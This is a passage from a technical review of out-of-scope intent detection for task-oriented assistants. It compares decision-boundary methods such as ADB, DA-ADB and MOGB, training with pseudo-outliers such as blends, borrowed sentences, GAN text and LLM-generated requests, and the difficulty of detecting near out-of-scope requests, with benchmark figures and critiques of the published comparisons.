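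DA-ADB, the successor that checks only the nearest ball, changes how the encoder learns. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Discriminative Representations and Decision Boundaries for Open Intent Detection*, make training concentrate on examples that lie almost as close to another intent's centroid as to the nearest one. They multiply each embedding by

$$\gamma = e^{\,d_2 - d_1}$$

where *d*<sub>1</sub> and *d*<sub>2</sub> are the distances to the nearest and second-nearest centroids. If these are 0.5 and 1.2, *γ* is 2.0. If they are 0.5 and 0.6, it is only 1.1. A further step compresses the length of the result to below 1, so that two embeddings that both started with length 1 would end up with lengths of 0.80 and 0.55. The shorter embedding gets lower scores and therefore has more influence on training. The boundary loss is the same as ADB's.

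In their comparison, DA-ADB raised F1 on BANKING77's unknown class from 85.1% to 86.6% with a quarter of the intents known, and from 67.3% to 69.4% with three quarters known. The learned radii usually worked better than larger or smaller ones, although widening them by a quarter helped slightly when three quarters of the intents were known.

Lorenc and colleagues kept one ball per intent but used the other intents' examples to set its size. Their procedure widens the ball until a weighted sum reaches zero, which happens at

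$$r = \frac{D_{\text{other}} + \beta\, D_{\text{own}}}{1 + \beta}$$

Here *D*<sub>own</sub> and *D*<sub>other</sub> are the average distances from the centroid to the intent's own examples and to all other intents' examples. The suggested *β* is the number of other examples divided by the number of the intent's own. With 19 equally large intents, *β* is 18, so if *D*<sub>own</sub> is 0.8 and *D*<sub>other</sub> is 2.0, the radius is 0.86. With 58 intents, the radius would be 0.82, so the other intents hardly affect the radius when there are many of them.

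### Several balls per intent

When a known intent's examples form two groups, an unknown request can also fall in the gap between them, inside the intent's ball. No single radius can exclude that gap and still include both groups. *Multi-Granularity Open Intent Classification via Adaptive Granular-Ball Decision Boundary* (Li, Ouyang and colleagues, 2024) therefore gives an intent several balls. It cites a test in which only 57% of CLINC150's intents fitted a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. This casts doubt on a single round boundary, though an intent can fail such a test without forming separate groups.

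The MOGB method starts with one ball containing the training examples of all known intents. It splits any sufficiently large ball in which fewer than 90% of the examples share an intent. To split a ball, it picks one random example of each intent in the ball and assigns every other example to the closest of these. It repeats this until no ball needs splitting, then discards balls that are too mixed or too small. Each remaining ball's radius is the average distance of its examples from its center. During training, MOGB alternates between forming balls and moving examples closer to the centers of balls for their own intent.

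With a quarter of BANKING77's intents known, MOGB had an F1 of 88.3% on the unknown class, compared with ADB's published 84.6%. With three quarters known, it scored 71.3% against 66.5%. But the extra balls did not produce this gain by themselves. Li, Ouyang and colleagues also tested the two parts separately on BANKING77 with a quarter of the intents known:

| Training | Balls per intent | Overall accuracy |
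|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | One | 78.8% |
| Ordinary | Several | 77.4% |
| MOGB's | One | 81.1% |
| MOGB's | Several | 83.1% |

With ordinary training, using several balls lowered accuracy. The same happened on StackOverflow, but not on SNIPS. On BANKING77 with 39 known intents, performance was best with 104 balls and worse with either 43 or 314.

Xu and colleagues published a simpler method in July 2026. It uses MiniLM, a small sentence encoder with 22 million parameters, without fine-tuning. K-means clustering divides each intent's examples into two clusters. Each cluster's radius is the average distance of its examples from its center, plus *λ* times the standard deviation. The method uses a simplified Mahalanobis distance that adjusts for the variance of each dimension but ignores correlations between dimensions. The system rejects a request if its distance from every center exceeds that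 cluster's radius. Separate small language models then choose an intent for the remaining requests.

The choice of radius affects how many known examples each method accepts. For the five distances in the earlier example, the different rules would give these results:

| Rule | Radius | Examples accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Median, as in ADB's loss | 0.60 | 3 of 5 |
| Average, as in MOGB | 0.80 | 3 of 5 |
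| Average plus 0.5 standard deviations, as Xu and colleagues use for CLINC150 | 1.02 | 4 of 5 |
| Average plus 1 standard deviation, as they use for the other datasets | 1.23 | 4 of 5 |

Xu and colleagues report an F1 of 86.5% on BANKING77's unknown class with three quarters of the intents known, compared with 67.3% for ADB. The comparison is unequal because their ADB figures match those in the DA-ADB paper, which used a different encoder and data split. When they removed the multi-cluster detector and had a later stage of their system reject requests instead, F1 was still 84.2%, so most of the lead over ADB on this dataset must come from something other than the clusters. On CLINC150, removing the detector lowered F1 much more, from 87.1% to 66.5%. They did not test the detector with one cluster per intent, so the value of the second cluster is unknown.

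### Detectors in a current toolkit

The open-source toolkit described in *OpenAutoNLU* (Arshinov, Boriskin and colleagues, 2026) includes some of these methods and chooses how to train according to how many examples the smallest intent has. If it has more than 80, the toolkit fine-tunes an encoder and can detect out-of-scope requests by marginal Mahalanobis distance. If it has between 6 and 80, the toolkit trains a sentence encoder with contrastive learning and can detect out-of-scope requests by the largest softmax probability. Developers can also choose a separate out-of-scope class.

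The toolkit sets its rejection threshold by generating strings of random letters to stand in for out-of-scope requests. Developers therefore don't have to collect examples, but a threshold that separates banking questions from gibberish may accept an unsupported banking question. In a test that mixed held-out intents, requests from another dataset and gibberish, the toolkit's F1 on the out-of-scope class was 43.3% for BANKING77 and 76.1% for SNIPS, which has far fewer intents. Developers can adjust a factor to make the threshold stricter or more lenient.

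### Comparisons with the same encoder

The DA-ADB paper shows how much of the improvement remains when every method uses the same BERT encoder. The table gives F1 on the unknown class, averaged over tests with 25%, 50% and 75% of the intents known. The first row is calculated from the share of unknown requests in each test.

| Method | BANKING77 | CLINC150 | StackOverflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject everything | 64% | 74% | 64% |
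| Softmax threshold of 0.5 | 44% | 62% | 25% |
| DOC | 71% | 87% | 66% |
| LOF, ordinary training | 65% | 87% | 6% |
| LOF, large-margin training | 65% | 87% | 36% |
| ADB | 77% | 89% | 84% |
| DA-ADB | 79% | 90% | 85% |

On CLINC150, plain LOF comes within about one percentage point of ADB, and large-margin training adds nothing. ADB is clearly better on BANKING77 and far better on StackOverflow, where LOF accepts nearly all unknown requests. Learned boundaries therefore seem more dependable across datasets than LOF, but not always much more accurate.

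DOC, which makes a separate yes-or-no decision for each intent, does far better here than in the original ADB paper, although both papers used BERT and come from largely the same team. With a quarter of BANKING77's intents known, DOC's F1 on the unknown class rose from 61.4% to 76.6%, while ADB's rose only from 84.6% to 85.1%, so ADB's lead shrank from 23 points to 8. With three quarters of StackOverflow's intents known, DOC's score rose from 16.8% to 65.3%. Zhang and colleagues had rerun the methods on a common software platform, so implementation differences probably explain much of the change.

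DA-ADB's smaller advantage is less certain. When Li, Ouyang and colleagues ran its released code with a quarter of BANKING77's intents known, it scored 84.3% on the unknown class, below ADB's published 84.6%. On SNIPS it scored 44.4%, compared with 58.9% for ADB.

Although the methods shared an encoder, softmax had a fixed threshold, as in the original ADB tests, while ADB learned its radii on each dataset. Comparing them by AUROC would remove this advantage, but the papers on ADB, DA-ADB and MOGB report only accuracy and F1. Podolskiy and colleagues did use AUROC in their tests of RoBERTa, and the gain from Mahalanobis distance over softmax confidence was small on CLINC150 and only 0.5 points on ROSTD. Much of ADB's lead over softmax may therefore come from choosing a better threshold, which is still useful to a developer who has no out-of-scope examples.

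The choice of encoder can matter as much as these refinements. Lorenc and colleagues tested their method with three sentence encoders and the same margin loss. With three quarters of the intents known, F1 on the unknown class ranged from 67.0% to 73.1% on BANKING77 and from 71.4% to 78.4% on CLINC150. With the best encoder, their method scored well above ADB's published 66.5% on BANKING77 but below ADB's 83.9% on CLINC150.

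## Training a classifier on artificial and borrowed out-of-scope examples

The detectors described so far learn only from supported requests and reject anything too far from them. A developer can also train the classifier on examples of what to reject. Real out-of-scope requests are expensive to collect, so researchers substitute pseudo-outliers, which can be sentences from other datasets, artificial embeddings, or requests generated by a program.

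### Outlier exposure

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, keep an ordinary classifier with *K* classes and add a second term to its training loss:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{in}}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{out}}}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(x')\Big]$$

The first term is the usual classification loss, which is small when a known example *x* gets a high probability for its correct label *y*. The second term is smallest when a pseudo-outlier *x*′ gets the same probability for every class. The constant *λ*, which was 1 in the text experiments, sets the weight of the second term.

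Suppose the developers of the bank assistant use the weather question as a pseudo-outlier. The classifier gives it probabilities of 60%, 27% and 13%, so the second term of the loss is 1.28, close to the minimum of 1.10 for three intents. If the probabilities were 98%, 1% and 1%, the term would be 3.08, and training would push hard toward a more even split. After training, the system rejects requests whose largest probability is below a threshold, as before.

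Hendrycks and colleagues used Wikipedia sentences as pseudo-outliers for three text classifiers, all small recurrent networks, then tested on other kinds of text. AUROC rose from 82.7% to 97.7% for newsgroup topics, from 82.1% to 99.3% for types of question, and from 61.6% to 89.3% for film reviews. A modern encoder has less room for improvement, since RoBERTa's largest probability already gives an AUROC of 97.1% on CLINC150.

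The choice of pseudo-outliers made a large difference. In the image experiments, training on known pictures with added random noise did not help the network detect new kinds of unknown image. Using more classes of outlier helped up to a point. The area under the precision-recall curve was 78.5% with ten classes, 85.1% with 30 and 85.3% with 50. For text, it helped to make the Wikipedia sentences look more like the known data. Otherwise the network could tell the two apart by a superficial feature that would be useless for detecting real unknown requests.

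### An extra class for everything else

A developer can instead give the classifier *K* + 1 outputs, one for each of the *K* intents and one for "out of scope", and train it with ordinary cross-entropy. The system rejects a request when the extra class has the highest probability, so it needs no threshold. Larson and colleagues had little success with this method on CLINC150, where they trained BERT on only 100 real out-of-scope queries. Hendrycks and colleagues also found that classifiers with a reject class did worse than those trained to give even probabilities.

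Zhan, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-Scope Intent Detection with Self-Supervision and Discriminative Training*, made the extra class work much better by supplying far more examples. Their method picks two training requests with different intents and blends their BERT embeddings *h<sub>α</sub>* and *h<sub>β</sub>*:

$$h^{\text{oos}} = \theta\, h_\beta + (1-\theta)\, h_\alpha$$

The method blends the embeddings of two requests, using a random weight *θ* between 0 and 1, and labels the result out of scope. Suppose a balance request has the two-dimensional embedding (2, 6), a transfer request has (8, 2), and *θ* is the weight on the transfer request. With *θ* = 0.5 the blend is the midpoint, (5, 4). With *θ* = 0.25 it is (3.5, 5), closer to the balance request. No sentence corresponds to either point. Making thousands of such points takes almost no computation.

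The method also borrows sentences from a collection of about half a million, drawn from reading-comprehension questions, Yelp reviews and film reviews. Each training batch contains roughly one borrowed sentence and four blends for every supported request. A small network with two hidden layers sorts all the embeddings into the *K* + 1 classes, and its loss also updates BERT.

The hidden layers are useful because a purely linear classifier would have a convex rejection region, so if it rejected two embeddings, it would also reject every point on the line segment between them. It therefore couldn't reject requests on opposite sides of an intent without also rejecting the supported requests directly between them.

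With a quarter of CLINC150's intents known, the method classified 88.4% of requests correctly, compared with 76.5% for the best baseline, which used the local outlier factor. But 80% of the requests in that test are unknown, so a system that rejected everything would have beaten every baseline. The baselines also didn't include the adaptive decision boundary (ADB), which scores 87.6% on the same test. ADB was more accurate than the method on the other two datasets, with 78.9% compared with 74.1% on BANKING77 and 86.7% compared with 68.7% on StackOverflow.

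Zhan and colleagues also trained the classifier with each kind of pseudo-outlier separately. The table gives overall accuracy on CLINC150.

| Pseudo-outliers in training | 25% of intents known | 75% of intents known |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8% | 57.4% |
| Borrowed sentences | 37.6% | 69.6% |
| Blends | 82.0% | 84.2% |
| Both | 88.4% | 88.1% |

Blends helped far more than borrowed sentences, probably because most of the unknown test requests belong to held-out intents. The encoder was not trained on those intents and is likely to represent them with features of several known ones, which would place them between the known intents. Borrowed film reviews are too different from such requests to help the classifier much.

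The source of the borrowed sentences had little effect on accuracy, which changed by less than one percentage point in either direction when BANKING77 questions replaced the large collection. This is a little surprising because CLINC150 has its own banking intents, so some of the BANKING77 questions may have been supported requests mislabeled as out-of-scope.

### Where the blends lie

Every blend lies on the line between two known examples. An unsupported request at (14, −2) is on the line through the two bank requests but beyond the transfer request, so no *θ* between 0 and 1 can produce it. The blends teach the classifier to reject the space between intents but give it no examples of what lies beyond them. Podolskiy and colleagues found that out-of-scope requests stand out in directions where supported requests hardly vary. In any such direction, a blend's value lies between those of the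 two examples it combines, so blends stand out even less than supported requests do. This may be why adding borrowed sentences still helped.

*DROID*, whose system also trains on blends, states that they "lie outside the convex hull of in-domain clusters". The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest convex region containing them, so it includes every blend of any two of them. If the claim is about all the known examples together, it is false by definition.

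It could instead mean that a blend lies outside the hull of each separate intent. That is usually true, but it doesn't show that the blend is out of scope. An intent in CLINC150 has 100 training examples, which can span at most 99 of the 512 dimensions in DROID's embedding space, so a blend normally leaves their hull as soon as it moves any distance toward an example of another intent. With *θ* = 0.001, it would be outside the hull and still practically identical to a supported request.

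Some blends therefore carry the wrong label. With *θ* = 0.95, the bank example gives (7.7, 2.2), which is 0.36 from the transfer request. If anything within a distance of 1 from either request shares its intent, 28% of the blends between them are in scope. A blend of two intents can also fall within a third, although this is less likely after fine-tuning. If the intents' centroids have length 1 and lie at right angles, as they nearly do in fine-tuned RoBERTa, the midpoint of two centroids is 0.71 from each of them and 1.22 from any other.

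On BANKING77, Zhan and colleagues found that accuracy was similar over a wide range of blend counts but dropped sharply at 5,000 per batch, against a default of 400. They suggest that more of the blends were falling inside known intents at that count. In *Estimating Soft Labels for Out-of-Domain Intent Detection*, Lang, Zheng and colleagues (2022) plotted blends for the same dataset and found some inside the clusters of known intents, though a two-dimensional plot of 768-dimensional data can show overlaps that don't exist.

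They have stronger evidence on another kind of pseudo-outlier, made by replacing phrases in supported requests. They had crowd workers read 1,000 of these, and up to 39% still expressed a supported intent.

### Softer labels

Lang and colleagues' remedy is to give each pseudo-outlier a label that is only partly "out of scope". If *ℓ*<sub>0</sub> is an example's original label, the new label is

$$\ell(x) = \alpha\,\ell_0(x) + (1-\alpha)\sum_j a_j\,\ell_0(x_j)$$

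The weights *a<sub>j</sub>* add up to 1 and are larger for examples whose embeddings are closer to *x*. In the experiments, *α* was 0.11. If transfer requests near a blend have 60% of the weight, balance requests 10% and other pseudo-outliers 30%, the blend's label becomes 53% transfer, 9% balance and 38% out of scope. The method then mixes in a small share of the predictions of a second classifier trained alongside the first.

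The next table gives F1 on the unknown class for four sources of pseudo-outliers, each used with the original (hard) labels and with soft ones. A quarter of the intents were known, and all of these systems also used ADB's boundaries.

| Pseudo-outliers | CLINC150, hard | CLINC150, soft | BANKING77, hard | BANKING77, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text from a generative network | 24% | 27% | 9% | 14% |
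| Borrowed sentences | 49% | 56% | 15% | 22% |
| Supported requests with replaced phrases | 93% | 94% | 87% | 90% |
| Blends | 93% | 95% | 85% | 92% |

ADB without pseudo-outliers scored 92% on CLINC150 and 85% on BANKING77. On BANKING77, blends with hard labels therefore added almost nothing, while soft labels raised the score by seven points. But with three quarters of BANKING77's intents known, soft labels lowered the score for requests with replaced phrases from 72% to 69%.

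The very low scores in the first two rows need another explanation, since ADB alone did so much better. The rule that Lang and colleagues describe may explain them. It gives the out-of-scope class its own ball and automatically rejects a request only if the request lies outside every ball. Borrowed sentences vary so much that their ball could contain nearly everything. The balls around the intents would then have no effect, and the decision would depend on an extra class trained only on text such as film reviews.

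### DETER and DROID

*Improved Out-of-Scope Intent Classification with Dual Encoding and Threshold-based Re-Classification* introduced DETER, the predecessor of DROID. Both systems train an extra class on blends and borrowed reading-comprehension questions, usually about 500 of each. They pass every request through two sentence encoders with fixed weights and train only the layers that follow, which have 1.6 million weights, compared with 125 million trained in Zhan and colleagues' system. Both also reject any request whose highest probability is below a threshold, set to 0.7 in the tests.

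With three quarters of BANKING77's intents known, *DROID* reports an F1 of 91.2% on the unknown class, compared with 69.4% for DA-ADB, the successor to ADB. However, DROID's test set also included CLINC150's 1,200 out-of-scope queries. These raised the unknown share from 25% to 46%, and the F1 from labelling every query unknown from 40% to 63%. The DA-ADB figure matches the one in that method's own paper, whose BANKING77 test did not include those queries.

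It is also unclear whether the two systems trained on questions from the held-out intents. The DETER paper says that "unselected intents" served as out-of-scope examples along with the blends, and both papers list the held-out intents' questions in the training column of their dataset tables. But DROID's description of its method mentions only blends and borrowed questions. If either system did train on the held-out intents, its training data included real examples of the requests it was supposed to detect as out-of-scope.

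The pseudo-outliers probably account for little of the lead. When the DROID team varied the number of pseudo-outliers from ten of each kind to 1,000, F1 on the unknown class was typically 95% to 98% on CLINC150 and BANKING77, even with few outliers. The encoder mattered more. One of DETER's two encoders had adapted to the style of user requests by training on unlabeled CLINC150 text. Replacing it with a generic version lowered F1 on BANKING77's known intents from 87.5% to 65.6% when a quarter of the dataset's intents were known.

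### Text from adversarial generators

Blends exist only as embeddings, so nobody can read them to check their labels. *OodGAN* (Marek, Auvray and colleagues, 2021) instead trains a network to write out-of-scope sentences. This generator writes a sentence word by word, a discriminator estimates whether the sentence is real, and an intent classifier computes the probability that it belongs to each supported intent. Training rewards the generator for sentences that the discriminator rates as real and for high entropy in the classifier's probabilities, so it should learn to write sentences that look like real requests but match no intent.

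Adding the two rewards together sometimes made the generator produce the same sentence over and over, so Marek and colleagues alternated between them. They also filtered out repeated sentences and those too similar to supported requests. For an assistant that handles alarms, reminders and weather, the output included "When should I unpack", "Do I need to pack to Galway this umbrella" and "Remind me of my 4pm and Game of Thrones alarm". The last of these looks like a supported request despite the filter.

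They then trained an intent classifier to make high-entropy predictions on these sentences, which has much the same aim as outlier exposure. On ROSTD, whose unknown requests are mostly far out-of-scope, AUROC rose from 97.6% to 99.0%, and the false rejection rate when the system caught 95% of out-of-scope requests fell from 8.1% to 2.6%. On CLINC150, AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.2%.

Marek and colleagues also tried and failed to reproduce an earlier generator's results on CLINC150. They blamed its autoencoder, the component that converts sentences to vectors and back, which restored only 0.37% of the words correctly in their version. In their reply, Zheng and Chen mostly blamed a weak intent classifier, but they also criticized how the generator was trained. Marek and colleagues had fully trained the intent classifier before they started training the generator. Zheng and Chen argue that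 an already trained classifier is too strong to give a beginning generator useful guidance, so the generator may learn to ignore it and write too many in-scope sentences. In their own system, they trained the two together from scratch.

They add that their plain softmax threshold, with no pseudo-outliers, had a higher AUROC on CLINC150 than OodGAN. OodGAN had a lower false positive rate at 95% recall, 26.1% against 39.7%, but the two teams may have calculated that rate differently. The safest comparison is between OodGAN and Marek and colleagues' own classifier without generated text, and OodGAN's gain over it on CLINC150 was very small.

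### Requests written by language models

Language models make it much easier to generate fluent pseudo-outliers. Li, Larson and Leach (2024), in *Generating Hard-Negative Out-of-Scope Data with ChatGPT for Intent Classification*, used ChatGPT to write out-of-scope requests that resemble supported ones. Classifiers missed these more often than ordinary out-of-scope requests, but training on them improved detection of both kinds. This is encouraging because developers can easily generate such requests for any list of intents.

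Generated text can be fluent and still have the wrong label. *Can Your Model Tell a Negation from an Implicature?* (2024) describes asking GPT-4 to negate "are there restrictions for carry-ons on Delta". The model wrote "are there no restrictions for carry-ons on delta", which has the same intent. The researchers avoided this by writing several opposite intents by hand and having the model rewrite each request to fit one of them. Zaera and colleagues instead pair a real request with candidate intents that leave out the correct one, so they don't need to write new text.

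Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*, compared generated text with real outliers. They used the language model Llama 3 70B to write the pseudo-outliers. For near outliers, the prompt included examples of the known data. For far outliers, the model first wrote a few examples from another subject and then used them as patterns for more. They then trained a smaller language model on two known classes and one extra class. The tasks were to identify toxic comments and harmful chatbot replies, so the results may not apply to a classifier with 77 intents. The table shows FPR95 (lower is better).

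| Known texts | Unknown texts | Largest probability, no outliers | Generated outliers | Real outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online comments | Math problems (far) | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Online comments | Film reviews (near) | 92% | 10% | 0.1% |
| Chatbot replies | Math problems (far) | 91% | 0% | 0.2% |
| Chatbot replies | Other types of harm, first set (near) | 90% | 56% | 22% |
| Chatbot replies | Other types of harm, second set (near) | 93% | 66% | 51% |

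Generated text worked as well as real text for far outliers. For near outliers, it worked much better than no examples but clearly worse than real ones. In the last row, the classifier missed half of the unknown texts even when trained on real outliers. The extra class can also reduce accuracy on the known classes. On the first set of other harms, that accuracy was 69% with the extra class and 84% without it.

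### Choosing a source

| Source | Cost | Realism | Requests it mainly helps to reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| People paid to write requests | Highest, because someone who knows every intent must check them | High | Those on the subjects in the writers' prompts |
| Borrowed sentences | Almost none | Real language, but seldom phrased as a request | Far out-of-scope |
| Blends | Almost none | No text at all | Those whose embeddings fall between known intents |
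| Supported requests with replaced phrases | Low, but many may still be in scope | Varies with the replacement | Near out-of-scope |
| Adversarial generators | An extra network to train, with unstable results | Often ungrammatical | Far out-of-scope, judging by OodGAN's results |
| Language models | Low, plus the cost of checking labels | High | Near or far, depending on the prompt |

For a new assistant, the most sensible choice seems to be a mixture of borrowed sentences and requests written by a language model to be close to each intent, with a person checking the close ones. Blends are easy to add, preferably with soft labels.

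The out-of-scope labels on all of these examples depend on the list of intents at the time of training. If the bank starts to support transfers abroad, any requests for one among the pseudo-outliers become mislabeled, and the classifier has already learned to reject them. The developers then have to find those examples, relabel or delete them, and retrain the classifier.

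## Why requests close to a supported intent are missed

Pseudo-outliers and distance scores both work better on film reviews and weather questions than on banking requests that a bank's assistant doesn't support. CLINC150 is a poor test of this weakness. Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues read 100 of its out-of-scope queries and found four about banking and none about credit cards. Few were to be expected, since Larson and colleagues collected the queries across ten domains and many general topics. If the test set has the same mix, a banking assistant could accept every unsupported banking query and lose only about four percentage points of out-of-scope recall.

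### Two datasets of near requests

Zhang and colleagues built two datasets in which the unknown requests are near out-of-scope, meaning that they resemble supported ones. For CLINC-Single-Domain-OOS, they treated CLINC150's banking and credit-card domains as two separate assistants with 15 intents each. They removed five intents from each assistant that were similar in meaning to some of the remaining ten. The banking assistant supports questions about the amount of a bill but not its due date. The credit-card assistant supports questions about a customer's credit score but not about how to improve it, and it handles damaged cards but not lost ones.

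BANKING77-OOS was built by removing 27 of the 77 intents at random. Some of the removed intents are very close to ones that were kept. For example, "card delivery estimate" was removed and "card arrival" was kept, but their questions sometimes mean the same thing, so some of the errors on this dataset come from its overlapping labels. Both datasets use CLINC150's own out-of-scope queries as the far requests.

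Qian and colleagues later held out intents from several more datasets, but some of their choices make the unknown requests less similar to the supported ones, because they removed the most similar intents together. From ROSTD they removed all three reminder intents, leaving alarms and weather. From SNIPS they removed both search intents, one for creative works and one for film screenings.

### Results with separately tuned thresholds

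Zhang and colleagues tested five pretrained encoders, each with a softmax threshold and trained without examples of unsupported requests. RoBERTa generally did best. The table shows its results with five training examples per intent.

| Assistant | Unsupported requests | In-scope accuracy | OOS recall | OOS precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | Near | 83.8% | 78.4% | 78.6% |
| Banking | Far | 83.8% | 97.0% | 92.9% |
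| Credit cards | Near | 64.5% | 86.8% | 63.3% |
| Credit cards | Far | 81.2% | 96.7% | 91.4% |
| BANKING77-OOS | Near | 43.0% | 83.1% | 46.3% |
| BANKING77-OOS | Far | 62.1% | 93.9% | 68.7% |

The researchers tuned the threshold separately for near and far requests, each time maximizing the sum of in-scope accuracy and OOS recall. High recall on near requests can therefore come from a very strict threshold that also rejects many supported requests. On BANKING77-OOS, the figures imply that RoBERTa rejected about 1,040 of the 2,000 supported questions in the near test, compared with about 430 in the far test. It still caught a smaller share of the unsupported questions in the near test. BERT's recall on the same near requests was higher, at 90.9%, but it classified only 25.4% of supported questions correctly. A live system has to use one threshold for both kinds of request because it can't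 know in advance which kind will arrive.

The banking assistant allows a fairer comparison. Its in-scope accuracy is the same in both rows, and the figures imply about 75 false rejections in each, so the threshold was probably the same too. The gap of almost 19 points in recall therefore reflects a real difference in how well the assistant detects near and far requests. Most of the gap in precision arises because the test has 1,000 far requests and only 350 near ones. With 350 far requests, precision on them would have been about 82% instead of 92.9%.

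Far requests mostly received lower confidence scores than supported ones, but the scores of near requests overlapped with those of supported requests. RoBERTa also tended to misclassify all the requests for a removed intent as one or two particular supported intents.

### Shared words

The simplest explanation is that requests close to a supported intent contain the same words as supported requests. The most common word shared by queries about due dates and queries about amounts is "bill", and the two intents about credit scores most often share "credit" and "score". Zhang and colleagues tested this on the pairs of intents that RoBERTa confused most. They replaced the five most frequent shared words in the unsupported queries with a blank, then classified the queries again.

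Most of the confused pairs remained confused after words were blanked out. One query became "i [blank] to [blank] what day i [blank] to [blank] my water [blank]", and RoBERTa assigned it with 84% confidence to the intent for the amount of a bill. It assigned another, "i'd [blank] to make my [blank] [blank] better", to the intent for changing a credit limit with 86% confidence.

The experiment shows that the error can occur without the shared words, but it doesn't rule them out as a cause. RoBERTa was trained to fill in blanks like these, and the missing word in "my water [blank]" is easy to guess in a banking assistant. The second query is stronger evidence because its prediction moved to a different intent from the one that shared its words, and the confidence was still high. A cleaner test would also remove the words from the training examples, so that the classifier couldn't learn to rely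 on them.

Sentence structure may also mislead a classifier. In *Revisit Overconfidence for OOD Detection*, Wu, He and colleagues (2022) describe a classifier that assigned "please clean the car windows" to a smart-home intent. They attribute the error to similar training examples such as "please lock the doors". To address this, they set a separate threshold for each intent. They group validation requests by highest-scoring intent and choose the threshold that best separates supported from unsupported requests in each group. With a recurrent network on CLINC150, this raised OOS recall from 44.5% to 62.0% without lowering F1 on supported intents.

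The method needs unsupported examples for tuning, and the validation set had only 100 for 150 intents, so at least 50 intents had none and kept the general threshold. When an intent has a close unsupported neighbor, a stricter threshold also rejects more requests that do belong to that intent.

### Topic and goal in the embedding

A second explanation is that embeddings represent what a request is about better than what the user wants done. *Can Your Model Tell a Negation from an Implicature?* tests this with sets of three utterances, such as "I want to order a pizza", "I need pizza" and "I don't want to order pizza". An encoder passes if it places the first utterance closer to the second, which has the same intent, than to the third. The four encoders in the study passed only 19% to 24% of the time. When the second utterance implied the intent without stating it, as "I am really hungry"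 does, they passed 2% to 4% of the time.

This test is demanding because the negated utterance keeps most of the original's wording. The embeddings also contain some information about the user's goal. When the researchers compared each negated utterance with two intent names, one for the original intent and one for its negation, 78% to 87% of the utterances were closer to the correct name. But the difference between wanting and not wanting a pizza has little effect on the distance between two utterances.

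Making a detector stricter about distance would also make it reject valid requests that only hint at an intent. With ten examples per intent, the best encoder classified 86% of ordinary requests correctly but only 34% of those that hinted at an intent. The second figure is lower partly because some hints could fit several intents. Even so, a tighter boundary would probably reject a customer who hints at an order by mentioning hunger before it rejects one who says they don't want pizza.

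### Features that training has no reason to keep

A classifier can learn to give more weight to the user's goal only where its training examples require it. Suppose the bank assistant represents each request by four features. None of its training examples involves another country, and the bank doesn't send money abroad.

| Request | Asks for an amount | Moves money | Reports a loss | Involves another country |
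|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check balance | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Transfer money | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Report lost card | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Send money abroad (unsupported) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Training changes each weight in proportion to the value of its feature. The last feature is 0 in every training example, so training never gives it a useful weight, and the common practice of shrinking all weights slightly at each step pushes this one toward zero. Suppose each intent ends up with a weight of 5 on its own feature and 0 on the others. A domestic transfer and the request to send money abroad then both get scores of 0, 5 and 0, and a probability of 98.7% for "transfer money".

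The blends that Zhan and colleagues use as "hard" pseudo-outliers don't help here, because blending two requests that each have a 0 in the last column gives another 0 there. A distance-based detector might do better, because the embedding still contains the 1 and no supported request varies in that direction, so the request would stand out. But fine-tuning changes the encoder as well as the final weights, and the usual training loss doesn't reward the encoder for preserving a feature that separates none of the known intents.

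The image network that could hardly tell dogs from its known classes had this problem. Li and colleagues also estimated how much information such networks lose by training a simple classifier directly on the features of both known and unknown images, which approximates the best that any detector using those features could do. On unknown images close to the known classes, more than 5% error remained even with a very large network pretrained on internet-scale data. For text, Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues found that recurrent networks trained on SNIPS represent whole sentences in only a few dimensions, with a separate cluster for each intent. This is what the explanation predicts, but the result concerns supported intents and doesn't show which distinctions the networks lost.

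If this explanation is right, training a classifier to make finer distinctions among its known intents should also help it notice unknown ones. Wu and colleagues trained a network on groups of intents that an earlier classifier had confused. With a single threshold for all intents, OOS recall on CLINC150 rose from 44.5% to 53.9%. But few of the queries in that test are close to any one domain. When Zhang and colleagues tried other forms of contrastive training on their own datasets, they saw no promising improvement. A network that learns to separate questions about a bill's amount from requests to pay it may still not recognize that a question about the due date is unsupported.

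Adding a class for unsupported requests has a similar limit. Li and colleagues trained an image network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". The network correctly put bottles and cans in "other" because they resemble cups, but it failed to do the same for hamsters and mice, which are closer to the known classes.

Even if an encoder preserved every feature, the detector would still have to distinguish the features that affect whether a request is supported from those that don't. For example, "Send $50 to my cat sitter" has a feature that no training example has, but the bank supports it. To accept this request and reject the foreign transfer, the detector must treat the destination country as relevant and the mention of a cat sitter as irrelevant.

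### More training examples

Some of the errors might come from having only five examples per intent. Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with ten. The next table gives the average of RoBERTa's in-scope accuracy and OOS recall, which is half the sum they used to tune the thresholds.

| Assistant | Near, 5 examples | Near, 10 examples | Far, 5 examples | Far, 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 81% | 82% | 90% | 92% |
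| Credit cards | 76% | 82% | 89% | 91% |
| BANKING77-OOS | 63% | 69% | 78% | 82% |

More examples improved detection of both near and far requests. The gap between the two narrowed for credit cards and BANKING77-OOS but widened slightly for banking. Having too few examples therefore makes detection worse overall, but it doesn't explain most of the extra difficulty of near requests.

With all 50 training examples per intent, RoBERTa's confidence on near requests went up. Extra examples of supported intents raise a classifier's confidence in its answers, which can include answers to questions absent from its training data. Li and colleagues found a similar effect in image classification, using a method that estimates the uncertainty in a network's weights. As they added training images of three known classes, this uncertainty shrank and detection of unknown classes got worse. Pretraining on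 dialogue didn't solve the problem either. ToD-BERT, an encoder pretrained on conversations with task-oriented systems, had a precision of only 43.8% on the near requests in BANKING77-OOS with five examples per intent.

### One request, two correct answers

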